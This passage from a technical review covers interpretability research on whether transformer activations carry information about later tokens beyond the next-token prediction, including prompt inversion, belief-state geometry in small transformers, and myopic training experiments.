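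On held-out instructions given to Llama-2 7B, the network recovered 27% of prompts exactly. It recovered 23% for the chat version of the model, while a similar network given a sampled reply instead of probabilities recovered none. Much of the information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, since reconstruction remained poor until the network received almost the entire distribution. Its success also depended partly on the prompts being of a familiar kind. Exact recovery from Llama-2 7B fell to 10.5% for programming tasks and 6.3% for a set of conversational requests. When the network made errors, it often preserved the form of the prompt but changed the details. For example, it reconstructed a question about whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* as one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer.

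Nazir and colleagues improved on these results mainly by using the predictions at several successive positions as the model wrote its reply. They recovered 24% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat from one prediction and 51% from 64 predictions. For programming tasks, the figure rose from 3% to 60%. In one case, the prompt words "felt" and "afraid" became recoverable only after the model had generated several tokens. Other successors to the earlier work, such as *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) and *PTP* (2026), use the generated text instead of the predictions.

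So a next-token distribution contains far more information about the prompt than its top few tokens suggest. These networks also recovered information from later predictions that they couldn't recover from the first. The generated tokens can't have added this information, because the model always chose its most likely token, which can be read off the previous distribution. Either the first distribution already contained the information in a form that the networks couldn't extract, or attention carried it from earlier positions to later ones without it showing up in the first prediction.

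### Upward and sideways

A middle-layer activation affects the next-token prediction at its own position and, through attention keys and values, the predictions at later positions. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call the paths to the activation's own prediction "direct" and the paths to later predictions "pre-cached". They call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token doesn't compute it. Such a feature can still help with predictions at later positions.

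A toy model with two tokens, A and B, shows how far the two effects can come apart. Let the activation at position $i$ in a middle layer be a pair of numbers $(a, b)$. The layers above it turn the first number into the next-token logits $(a, -a)$. At a later position $j$, an attention head reads only from position $i$, its value matrix copies the second number, and the model turns that number into the logits $(b, -b)$. Now compare the activations $h = (1, 2)$ and $h' = (1, -2)$:

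| | $h = (1, 2)$ | $h' = (1, -2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits at position $i$ | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Probability of A as the next token | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Logits at position $j$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(-2, 2)$ |
| Probability of A at the later position | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The full-run next-token distance between $h$ and $h'$ is exactly zero, while the KL divergence between the later predictions is about 3.86. The pullback metric gives the same verdict as the full run. At $h$ it is

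$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

so a change to the second number has no length, however large the change. In the couplet, the first number would correspond to whether the second line opens with "and", and the second number to its rhyme.

This is consistent with the rank argument. Layers add to the residual stream, so by default the second number would stay in the stream at position $i$ through the final layer and affect the logits there. If the unembedding matrix has full rank, the logits can match only if some layer cancels the number by adding $-b$ after the attention head at $j$ has read it. Both final activations at $i$ are then $(1, 0)$. In a trained network this cancellation would rarely be perfect, so we should expect next-token distances to be very small rather than zero.

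Something close to this happens at the first token of a text in Llama 2. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that an early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model adds a very long vector there, almost entirely within the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds least. Attention heads at later positions attend to this vector, called an attention sink, when they have nothing useful to fetch. The last few layers erase the vector and write the first position's own prediction. The activation therefore serves later positions in the middle layers and next-token prediction only at the end. But the first token is a fixed marker that opens every text, so its activation is always the same and gives later positions no information about the particular text.

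Cancedda suspected that models use these directions to carry long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. He tested this by swapping the components of activations along these directions between texts, which leaves the first token unaffected. The model's loss changed little, so he concluded that the directions serve mainly as attention sinks.

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exchange on sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. A model can predict the repeated tokens only by copying them from the first half. In Qwen3-8B, exchanging these components in four consecutive layers reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%, while the loss on ordinary text stayed close to normal for most choices of layers. A control exchange along other directions did equal damage on ordinary text but left copying largely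 intact. In a second experiment, they shuffled the components among the positions of a text that contradicted a well-known fact. Qwen3-8B's preference for the text's answer fell from 88% of cases to 22%, but its recall of facts when it was given no text hardly changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the preference fell only from 83% to 65%.

These directions therefore carry information about the text that the logit lens would barely show. The experiments don't establish that this information moves to other positions, because Kuleshova and colleagues changed every position except the first. Later layers at the same position may turn a component that doesn't show up in the lens into an ordinary part of the next-token prediction, which would affect the full-run distance but not the lens distance.

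### Equal in which context?

The next-token prediction also depends on what later layers take in from earlier positions, if the activation comes from any layer before the last. Two activations may therefore give the same prediction when each stays in its own text, or when a researcher patches both into the same text.

Two activations can give the same prediction in their own texts but different predictions when patched into the same text, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the toy model adds a number $s$, fetched from earlier text, to the activation's first number $a$ before it predicts the next token, so that the logits become $(a+s, -a-s)$. Let one text have $a = 1$ and $s = 0$, and another $a = 0$ and $s = 1$. Both texts give A a probability of 0.881, but if we patch the second activation into the first text, the probability drops to 0.5. Conversely, if both texts have $a = 1$ but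 $s$ is 0 in one and 1 in the other, the probabilities of A are 0.881 and 0.982, and patching either activation into the other text changes nothing.

It is easy to find two activations that give the same next-token logits, each in its own text, but this proves little about the activations. The couplet prompts that end in "fright" and "pain" may both lead the model to begin the next line with "and", then to end it with different rhymes. The two prompts are then next-token-equivalent states, meaning they have the same next-token distribution but different distributions over longer continuations. The activation at the line break need not contain this difference, and Ma and Rui's patches suggest that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B make little use of the difference at that position.

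Patching the activation at the line break while keeping the following words fixed can show that the activation itself carries the difference. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a patch after layer 20 changes only the keys and values that layers 21 and above compute at that position. If attention in layer 15 had already copied the information to later positions, the patch would not change those copies.

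Two activations that give the same next-token logits in one text may give different logits in another. The remaining layers compute queries from an activation and use them to retrieve information from earlier positions. Two activations might produce queries that differ only in whether they match a person's name. They would then give the same next-token prediction in a text without names, but might give different predictions if a name appeared earlier in the text.

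## Do trained transformers keep apart states that predict the same next token?

A hand-built toy model can store a number that doesn't affect the next-token logits and use it later, but trained transformers may not do the same. This is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody knows the true probabilities of its continuations, so researchers train small transformers on sequences from a known random process. They can then calculate exactly which sequences have the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. In the best-known of these experiments, researchers could tell such sequences apart from a trained transformer's activations, but only when they read all of its layers together.

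### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The processes in these experiments are hidden Markov models. At each step, such a model is in one of several hidden states. It emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. For example, the Zero-One-Random process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are $S_0$, which emits the 0; $S_1$, which emits the 1; and $S_R$, which emits the random bit.

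An observer who knows the process but not its current state can still assign a probability to each state. This distribution is the belief state, written as a row vector $\eta$. To update it, the observer uses one matrix per token, $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to state $j$ if it is now in state $i$. With the states in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$,

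$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the probability of the next token and the belief state after it are

$$P(x \mid \eta) = \eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. Before any tokens, the three states are equally likely, so $\eta = (\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. If the first token is 0, it came from $S_0$ or $S_R$, and $S_0$ is twice as likely because it always emits 0. The new belief state is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, 0)$. If a 1 follows, the process can't have been in $S_0$, so it was in $S_1$ and is now certainly in $S_R$. If the two tokens come in the other order, the 1 gives $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$ and the 0 then gives $(\tfrac12,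 \tfrac12, 0)$.

| Text so far | Belief state $(S_0, S_1, S_R)$ | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The third column is the probability of $S_0$ plus half the probability of $S_R$, which is 1/2 each time. The last column gives the probability that the token after next is 0. After "01" the process emits a random bit and then always a 0, so this probability is 1. After "10" the process is equally likely to be in $S_0$, which emits 0 and then 1, or in $S_1$, which emits 1 and then a random bit. The probability is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. With no text, all three states remain equally likely after one step, so the probability stays at 1/2.

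These are next-token-equivalent states. Every next-token distance between them is zero if the model predicts perfectly, although their belief states are far apart.

### Mess3

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained only on next-token prediction represent belief states. Their transformers had four layers, activations with 64 entries and a context of ten tokens. They trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state emits one token more often than the others, and the process tends to stay in the same state.

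The team ran the trained model on all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief state $b_i$ for each. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for input $i$. This is a linear probe with a probability distribution as its target. A belief over three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle, and the regression recovered the fractal in fine detail from the activations in the final layer.

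Regression can produce a desired shape from unrelated data, so the team ran several controls. They repeated the analysis during training and saw the fractal emerge gradually as the error fell. They fitted the regression to a random 20% of the inputs and got a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which preserves the fractal but breaks its connection to the texts. The regression then mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

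Mess3 can't show that activations contain more than the next-token prediction, however. With the team's settings, the probability that the next token is A is

$$P(\mathrm{A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\, b_{\mathrm{A}},$$

where $b_{\mathrm{A}}$ is the probability of the state that favours A. The same formula holds for B and C. The next-token probabilities thus determine the belief state exactly, and a model that represented only those probabilities would have passed every one of these tests.

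### Random-Random-XOR

Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on Random-Random-XOR, a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states: one for the start of a triple, two for the possible values of the first bit, and two for the possible values of the coming XOR. An observer reading the output can be in any of 36 belief states, and in most of them the observer can't yet tell which hidden state the process is in.

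Many of these belief states give the same next-token prediction. Suppose an observer knows where the triples begin. The next token is 0 with probability 1/2 at the start of a triple, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. The token after that is also 0 with probability 1/2 in all three cases. The states differ only in which pairs of tokens can come next. At the start of a triple, all four pairs are equally likely, but after a first bit of 0 the next two tokens must be 00 or 11, and after a first bit of 1 they must be 01 or 10.

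A regression also recovered this process's belief states from the transformer. To test whether next-token predictions could explain the result, the team measured the distance between each pair of recovered states, then compared it with the distance between the true belief states and the distance between the correct next-token probabilities. The recovered distances closely matched the true ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship), but matched the next-token distances much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31.

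The 0.31 mainly reflects Random-Random-XOR rather than the transformer. The regression was trained to reproduce belief states, so if it succeeds, distances in its output will have roughly the same correlation with next-token distances as distances between the true belief states do. The evidence about the transformer is the 0.95, which, given the 0.31, a model that represented only its next-token predictions could not have reached. The 0.95 covers all pairs of states, not only those with equal predictions, but it would be hard to achieve if the model had merged all of the many states whose predictions are equal.

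### Spread across the layers

The team found these belief states in different places for the two processes. For Mess3, the regression succeeded using the final layer alone. For Random-Random-XOR, no single layer represented the belief states well, and the regression succeeded only when the team concatenated the activations from all layers at a position into one vector.

An activation belongs to one layer, so the experiment does not show that any single activation contains the whole belief state. No component of the transformer reads the concatenated vector, either. But attention heads in each layer read that layer's activations at earlier positions, so the model could in principle use information spread across layers.

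A linear regression couldn't recover the belief state from the final layer, even though that layer could have held it. Unlike a large language model, this small transformer has far fewer logits (two) than entries in its final activation (64), so most changes to that activation don't affect the prediction.

Concatenating the four layers also gives the regression 256 regressors instead of 64. A regression on all layers can never fit the data it is trained on worse than a regression on one of them, even if the extra layers contain nothing useful. This matters more when there are fewer different inputs. Mess3 can produce 88,572 different texts of up to ten tokens, more than a thousand for each of the 64 entries in a layer. Random-Random-XOR can produce only 1,046, about four for each of the 256 concatenated entries, because the XOR rule excludes many sequences. If each of these 1,046 texts counts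 once, a regression on all 256 entries would explain about 24% of the variation in completely random targets, compared with about 6% for a single layer.

This advantage is too small to explain a nearly perfect fit, but it makes the contrast between one layer and all layers look larger than it is. The regression's error fell during training as the Random-Random-XOR transformer got better at predicting the next token. This is some evidence against chance, because the number of regressors stayed the same and so can't explain the drop. But Shai and colleagues show the shuffling and cross-validation controls only for Mess3, where they are least needed. To settle the question for Random-Random-XOR, they would need to test the concatenated regression on texts that weren't used to fit it and compare it with single layers that have equally many entries.

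### Why a model might keep the distinction

In theory, any difference in the probabilities of later text must eventually affect some next-token prediction. In the Zero-One-Random process, "01" and "10" give the same next-token prediction. If the next token is 0, "010" must continue with 0, because the last token was the random bit and a new cycle begins, while "100" must continue with 1. A model that can't tell these two cases apart will give a wrong prediction for at least one of them, which raises its training loss.

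This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep only a fixed-size hidden state. If such a network stops distinguishing "01" from "10", it can't recover the difference later. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that the hidden state of a recurrent network with optimal next-token predictions must therefore contain all the information the past provides about the entire future.

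When a transformer reads the third token of "010", its attention heads can still access the first two, so it doesn't need to have stored a belief state at the second position. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and hypothesize that the layers at each position together contain all the information needed to predict the future as well as possible.

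A transformer can predict perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein chose the weights of one by hand so that it solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly, and its belief states are not linearly represented. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a next-token predictor can exist for which the input to the output head is not a belief state, and that the same holds for models trained to predict several tokens at once. This is consistent with the missing belief states in the final layer of the Random-Random-XOR transformer. The linear representation is therefore a result of training, and researchers have since tried to explain it by following the gradients. Other trained models merge some states that allow the same next tokens.

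### Other processes and architectures

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) applied the method to four processes, using transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. Three of the processes have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states. Their belief states are vectors that follow the same update rule but need not be probability distributions. For two of the processes, these vectors describe the state of a small quantum system. The ordinary networks learned to represent the vectors because a few real numbers are enough to summarise the information the past contains about the future.

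Riechers and colleagues also ran the same regression, again on all layers together, on networks with random weights, a control that was missing for Random-Random-XOR. The random networks gave much larger errors with the same number of regressors. To limit overfitting, the team used cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise the regression, but they then fitted the final version to all the data.

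The paper describes only one of its four processes, FRDN, as having next-token probabilities that don't determine the belief state through a linear map. FRDN has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, while its belief states vary in three dimensions. All four architectures represented these belief states far better after training than before. But FRDN is a weaker test than Random-Random-XOR because each $a$ resets the process, so the belief state then depends only on the number of $b$'s since the last $a$. Within the model's eight-token context, no two of these counts give exactly the same next-token prediction.

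Some FRDN states give nearly the same next-token probabilities. After an $a$ and six $b$'s, the next token is $b$ with probability 0.71, and after an $a$ and seven $b$'s, with probability 0.72. If another $b$ follows, the probability of a further $b$ is 0.72 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so a good predictor has to distinguish them. But such long runs of $b$'s are rare, and the regression weights each text by its probability, so a network could confuse the two cases with little effect on its score. FRDN therefore supports the conclusion that belief representations come from training, but adds little evidence about whether transformers keep apart states with equal predictions.

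### How attention builds a belief state

A successful regression doesn't reveal how a transformer computes belief states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for transformers with one layer trained on Mess3. Bayesian updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the one before. Attention instead processes all earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. The best it can do is to start from the belief without any context and let each token correct it independently:

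$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. In Mess3, each correction shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ per token of distance, where $x$ is the probability of moving to a particular other state. Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the trained attention weights. After the attention block, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the formula's output for a middle range of settings and differed visibly from the true belief states. The MLP then transformed this fractal into the shape formed by the true belief states.

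The formula also predicts that the corrections alternate in sign when $x$ is greater than 1/3, because the factor is then negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. Transformers with one head did perform worse in this case. Those with two heads learned the predicted solution, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

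This makes it more plausible that the model uses belief states to compute its predictions, and that they are not just something a regression can extract. But the study covers only Mess3, where the belief state and the next-token prediction contain the same information, so it doesn't explain how a transformer keeps states apart when their next-token predictions are equal.

### Larger state spaces

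The processes in the 2024 study had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for board games or natural language, a belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a transformer would have to compress it.

A transformer could compress its belief state by treating the process as several independent parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. A full belief state over all combinations of hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five parts need only 10. Although nothing in the data marked the parts, 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations lay in 11 dimensions, and the parts occupied nearly orthogonal directions.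 A larger model with 480 entries per activation, enough for the full belief state, gave similar results, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the factoring.

They then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which makes the uncertainties about the five parts depend on one another. Keeping a separate belief about each part then loses some information that would improve predictions. The transformers still moved to about 10 dimensions early in training. They stayed close to that number with 20% noise, but with more noise they later added dimensions and recovered some of that information. So a transformer may fail to keep some differences between belief states even when those differences would help its predictions.

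This study doesn't test states with identical next-token predictions either, because, according to the paper, each part's belief state in its processes corresponds one-to-one to the distribution of that part's next output. Of the experiments described here, Random-Random-XOR is the clearest test of whether transformers keep apart states whose predictions are exactly equal.

### Do models use these belief states?

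Shai and colleagues state that their 2024 experiments show only that the transformers represent belief states. They did not test whether the transformers use these states to perform Bayesian updates.

Mess3 is well suited to testing this because the correct prediction for every belief state is known. A researcher can change an activation so that the regression maps it to a different belief state, then check whether the model's prediction changes to the one that Bayes' rule requires. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the original Mess3 transformer for such a test. It argues that probes without regularisation tend to select features that don't behave correctly under intervention. This is a concern for the 2024 study, which used unregularised linear regression. Later work has begun to go beyond goodness of fit. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of interacting agents, includes an experiment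 that patches belief states, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark that includes causal tests and a comparison with an untrained transformer.

For Random-Random-XOR, the test would have to measure later predictions. A researcher could take one text whose current triple began with 0 and another whose triple began with 1, and patch the activations at the first bit from one run into the other. The immediate prediction should remain 1/2, but if both runs then receive the same second bit, the prediction for the XOR should switch. Patching only one layer might not be enough, because the belief state is spread over several. Even patching every layer after the embedding could fail if the model computes the XOR by reading the first bit directly from its token embedding. The patch should therefore leave the embedding unchanged, so that a failure would suggest that the model uses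 it this way.

### Belief states in large language models

Some evidence suggests that models trained on ordinary text form the same kind of representation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted open-source language models with sequences from hidden Markov models, which the language models can learn to predict from the prompt alone. It reports that the language models' activations linearly represent belief states and that the directions involved have a causal effect. This can be tested because the correct belief states can be calculated for these artificial sequences.

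For natural language, no one knows the hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for them in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Beliefs over a few hidden states would form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, so Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity formed such a shape and found 13 candidates.

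Such a shape can also arise if each feature covers a different kind of context, so Levinson tested whether a position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. In one of the five, the corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. Steering the model towards a corner of this group to produce the intended kind of text scored 0.419, the highest of any group, but a random group scored 0.358. The first-, second- and third-person group had also passed the prediction test only for activations near the corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

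His main test also measures success by next-token probabilities. It can find a group of features that represents a mixture of possibilities relevant to the next word, but it would miss a group that distinguishes only between later continuations, such as two rhymes that both allow the next line to begin with "and".

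## Why would next-token training produce information about later tokens?

Training can lead a transformer to store information that is useless for the next token, because its errors at later positions also depend on what it stored at earlier ones. Let $\mathcal{L}_i = -\log p(w_{i+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_i)$ be the prediction error at position $i$, so that the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of these errors. Training adjusts the network by following the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each quantity. For an activation $x_i^{\ell}$, the gradient is

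$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial x_i^{\ell}} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial x_i^{\ell}} .$$

The first term comes from the next-token prediction at the activation's own position. The other terms come from later positions through attention, and they are zero at the last layer.

In the toy model with the activation $(a, b)$, $b$ has no effect on $\mathcal{L}_i$ but sets the logits $(b,-b)$ at a later position $j$. If the correct token at $j$ is A and $b$ is 0, then $\partial \mathcal{L}_j/\partial b = -1$, so a training step raises $b$. Over many texts, the layers below can learn to set $b$ according to which token will be correct at $j$.

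janus (2023) described this mechanism in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* and concluded that a model can give up some accuracy on the next token to gain more later. The post cites experiments in which models recalled facts about a noun as soon as it appeared. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is almost certainly "is", and the tower's location doesn't help to predict that.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

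Later positions often use information from earlier ones, but training may not have put it there for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at one position that is useful only for later predictions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the current prediction are also the most useful for later ones, so later positions use by-products of the current prediction.

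For example, a model would be pre-caching if it computed the sound of "fright" at the line break only to help choose a rhyme at the end of the next line. It might instead represent fear at the line break because the poem's mood helps it choose the next word. If an attention head later uses that representation to choose "night", the representation is a breadcrumb.

To separate the hypotheses, Wu and colleagues trained models without the later terms in the gradient, which they call myopic training. The forward computation stays the same, so later positions can still read earlier activations and learn how best to read them. But when training works backwards through the network, it treats those earlier activations as constants, so an error at position $j$ never changes what the model computes at position $i$. Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

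$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

where the last argument stands for the weights at position $i$ and the others for the weights at earlier positions. In other words, no other weights would give better immediate predictions from what the earlier positions supply.

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. The breadcrumbs hypothesis predicts a small gap. Researchers estimate the gap by training one model of each kind.

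### A task that needs pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $r_n$ from a standard normal distribution and a switch $s_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = s_n \sum_{k=1}^{10} \sin(10\, r_{n-k}) + (1-s_n)\, r_n .$$

The sine of $10\,r_n$ can affect only the next ten outputs, not $y_n$. A two-layer transformer can compute this sine at every position in its first layer, then add up the ten previous sines in its second. Otherwise, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

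With $p = 1$, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.0074. The myopic model's loss was 1.26, the same as for a model that always outputs zero. With $p = 0.01$, the losses (divided by $p$ to make them comparable) were 0.096 for the ordinary model and 1.10 for the myopic one. Here about 90% of the sines never contribute to any output, yet the ordinary model learned to compute them. A linear probe could read $\sin(10\,r_n)$ from its activations after the first layer. The probe can't have computed the sine itself, because a number and the sine of ten times that number are almost uncorrelated.

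In a second test, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a fixed length. Predicting another padding zero is trivial, so the network could use those positions to work on the product. Ordinary models did better with more padding, and solved 99% of products of two five-digit numbers when the numbers were padded to ten digits. The myopic model's accuracy on such products fell from 39% to 5% when the padded length rose from five digits to ten. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer input also made it harder for the myopic model to attend to the right digits.

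### Language models

These tasks show that transformers can learn to pre-cache, but ordinary text may rarely require it. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million text sequences of up to 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

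The myopia gap is only 0.12. Removing access to earlier positions raises the loss by 2.05, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Not all of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs, because attention can also read the earlier tokens themselves, which are available from the embeddings without further computation.

Training doesn't push the third model in the table to store information for later positions, because the model reads activations at earlier positions from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. It improves on the ordinary model by only 0.02, which suggests that ordinary training gives up very little next-token accuracy to help predict later tokens. The ordinary model could still be doing a lot of pre-caching, because if its residual stream has room to spare, it can store information for later without hurting its current prediction.

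Wu and colleagues then continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, once normally and once myopically. The gap between the two grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, and they no longer consider it negligible at 2.8 billion. janus reports the same trend in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and warns against treating the experiments as strong evidence.

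The steepness of the trend in the Pythia models is uncertain. The myopic runs started from models that had already gone through ordinary training, so any pre-cached features were already in place, which could make the measured gaps too small. The larger models also trained with smaller batches, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model took eight times as many update steps as the 160-million-parameter model. This gave myopic training more opportunity to erase those features in the larger model.

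In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether an activation's two roles, predicting the next token and storing information for later ones, interfere with each other. They inserted an extra token after every input token and had the model predict the next token there. Beyond a window of 64 tokens, later positions could read only the input tokens' keys and values. The loss was 0.042 lower than a standard transformer's at 53 million parameters and 0.068 lower at 1.68 billion.

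However, the growth with size seems to come from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a control that takes the same extra step but predicts and stores information at the same position. Their design beat this control by about 0.02 at all five model sizes. So prediction and storage compete only mildly, and the competition doesn't appear to get worse in larger models.

### Circuit sharing

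Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing can also lead a model to hold information that its next prediction doesn't need. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns to compute where it helps may also appear where it doesn't. Suppose a model often sees search queries such as "Eiffel Tower Paris tickets" and learns to recall the city right after the tower's name. The same weights may then recall Paris after "The Eiffel Tower" in an ordinary sentence, even though the next word is "is".

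They separate the three sources by splitting the gradient. For a chosen activation $x_i^{\ell}$, let $\mathcal{L}_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ be the error at position $j$ with a stop-gradient on that activation. The stop-gradient leaves the activation's value unchanged when the model makes its predictions, but treats it as a constant when training works backwards. The gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$ then has these parts:

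$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct:}\quad & \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\\
\text{pre-cached:}\quad & \sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)\\
\text{shared:}\quad & \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_j^{\mathrm{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

Each subtraction leaves only the training signal that passes through the activation. The direct part comes from the activation's own next-token prediction, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions. The shared part is the signal that bypasses the activation but still changes the weights that compute it. The three parts add up to the full gradient because the stop-gradient terms cancel.

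Circuit sharing changes how we should read the earlier experiments. Myopic training removes the features that come from pre-caching and keeps those that come from circuit sharing, so a small myopia gap doesn't show that each feature helps predict the next token at the position where it appears. Similarly, a probe that finds information irrelevant to the next token hasn't necessarily found pre-caching. But circuit sharing can't explain a feature that doesn't help with the immediate prediction at any position, because the weights can only learn such a feature from later predictions.

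### Majority and Conditioned Majority

Rofin and colleagues tested this reasoning on two tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. Every sequence begins with ten random tokens. In Majority, the next ten tokens repeat the most frequent token from the first ten, with ties broken at random. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often came right after the token A. Neither fact helps predict the next token during the random part.

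The experiment used two-layer transformers, trained with and without myopic training. Some used the same weights throughout, while others used separate weights for the two halves, which prevents the halves from sharing circuits. The table gives the accuracy on the first token after the random part.

| Task | Ordinary, same weights | Ordinary, separate weights | Myopic, same weights | Myopic, separate weights |
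|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Majority needs no preparation, because one attention head can count the earlier tokens directly. In the intended solution to Conditioned Majority, the first layer marks every token that follows an A, and the second layer counts the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help with the prediction at its own position, so myopic training gives the model no reason to learn it.

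Rofin and colleagues also probed the activations during the random part. For Majority, they probed for the most frequent token so far, and for Conditioned Majority, they probed for whether the previous token was A. The probes did worst when they blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and did better when they allowed either one.

To find out which part of the gradient had produced a feature, they trained each model twice. After the first run they fitted a probe with direction $f$ to the final weights $\theta^*$. They then repeated the run with the same random seed and the same order of data, and at every step they measured how far the feature still was from its final value:

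$$R(\theta) = \tfrac12\big(f^\top x_i^{\ell}(\theta) - f^\top x_i^{\ell}(\theta^*)\big)^2 .$$

A part of the gradient counts as influential if following it reduces $R$. In Majority, the feature in the random part came mainly from circuit sharing. In Conditioned Majority, it came from pre-caching when the two halves had separate weights. When the halves shared weights, there was no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that this model had learned a less robust shortcut.

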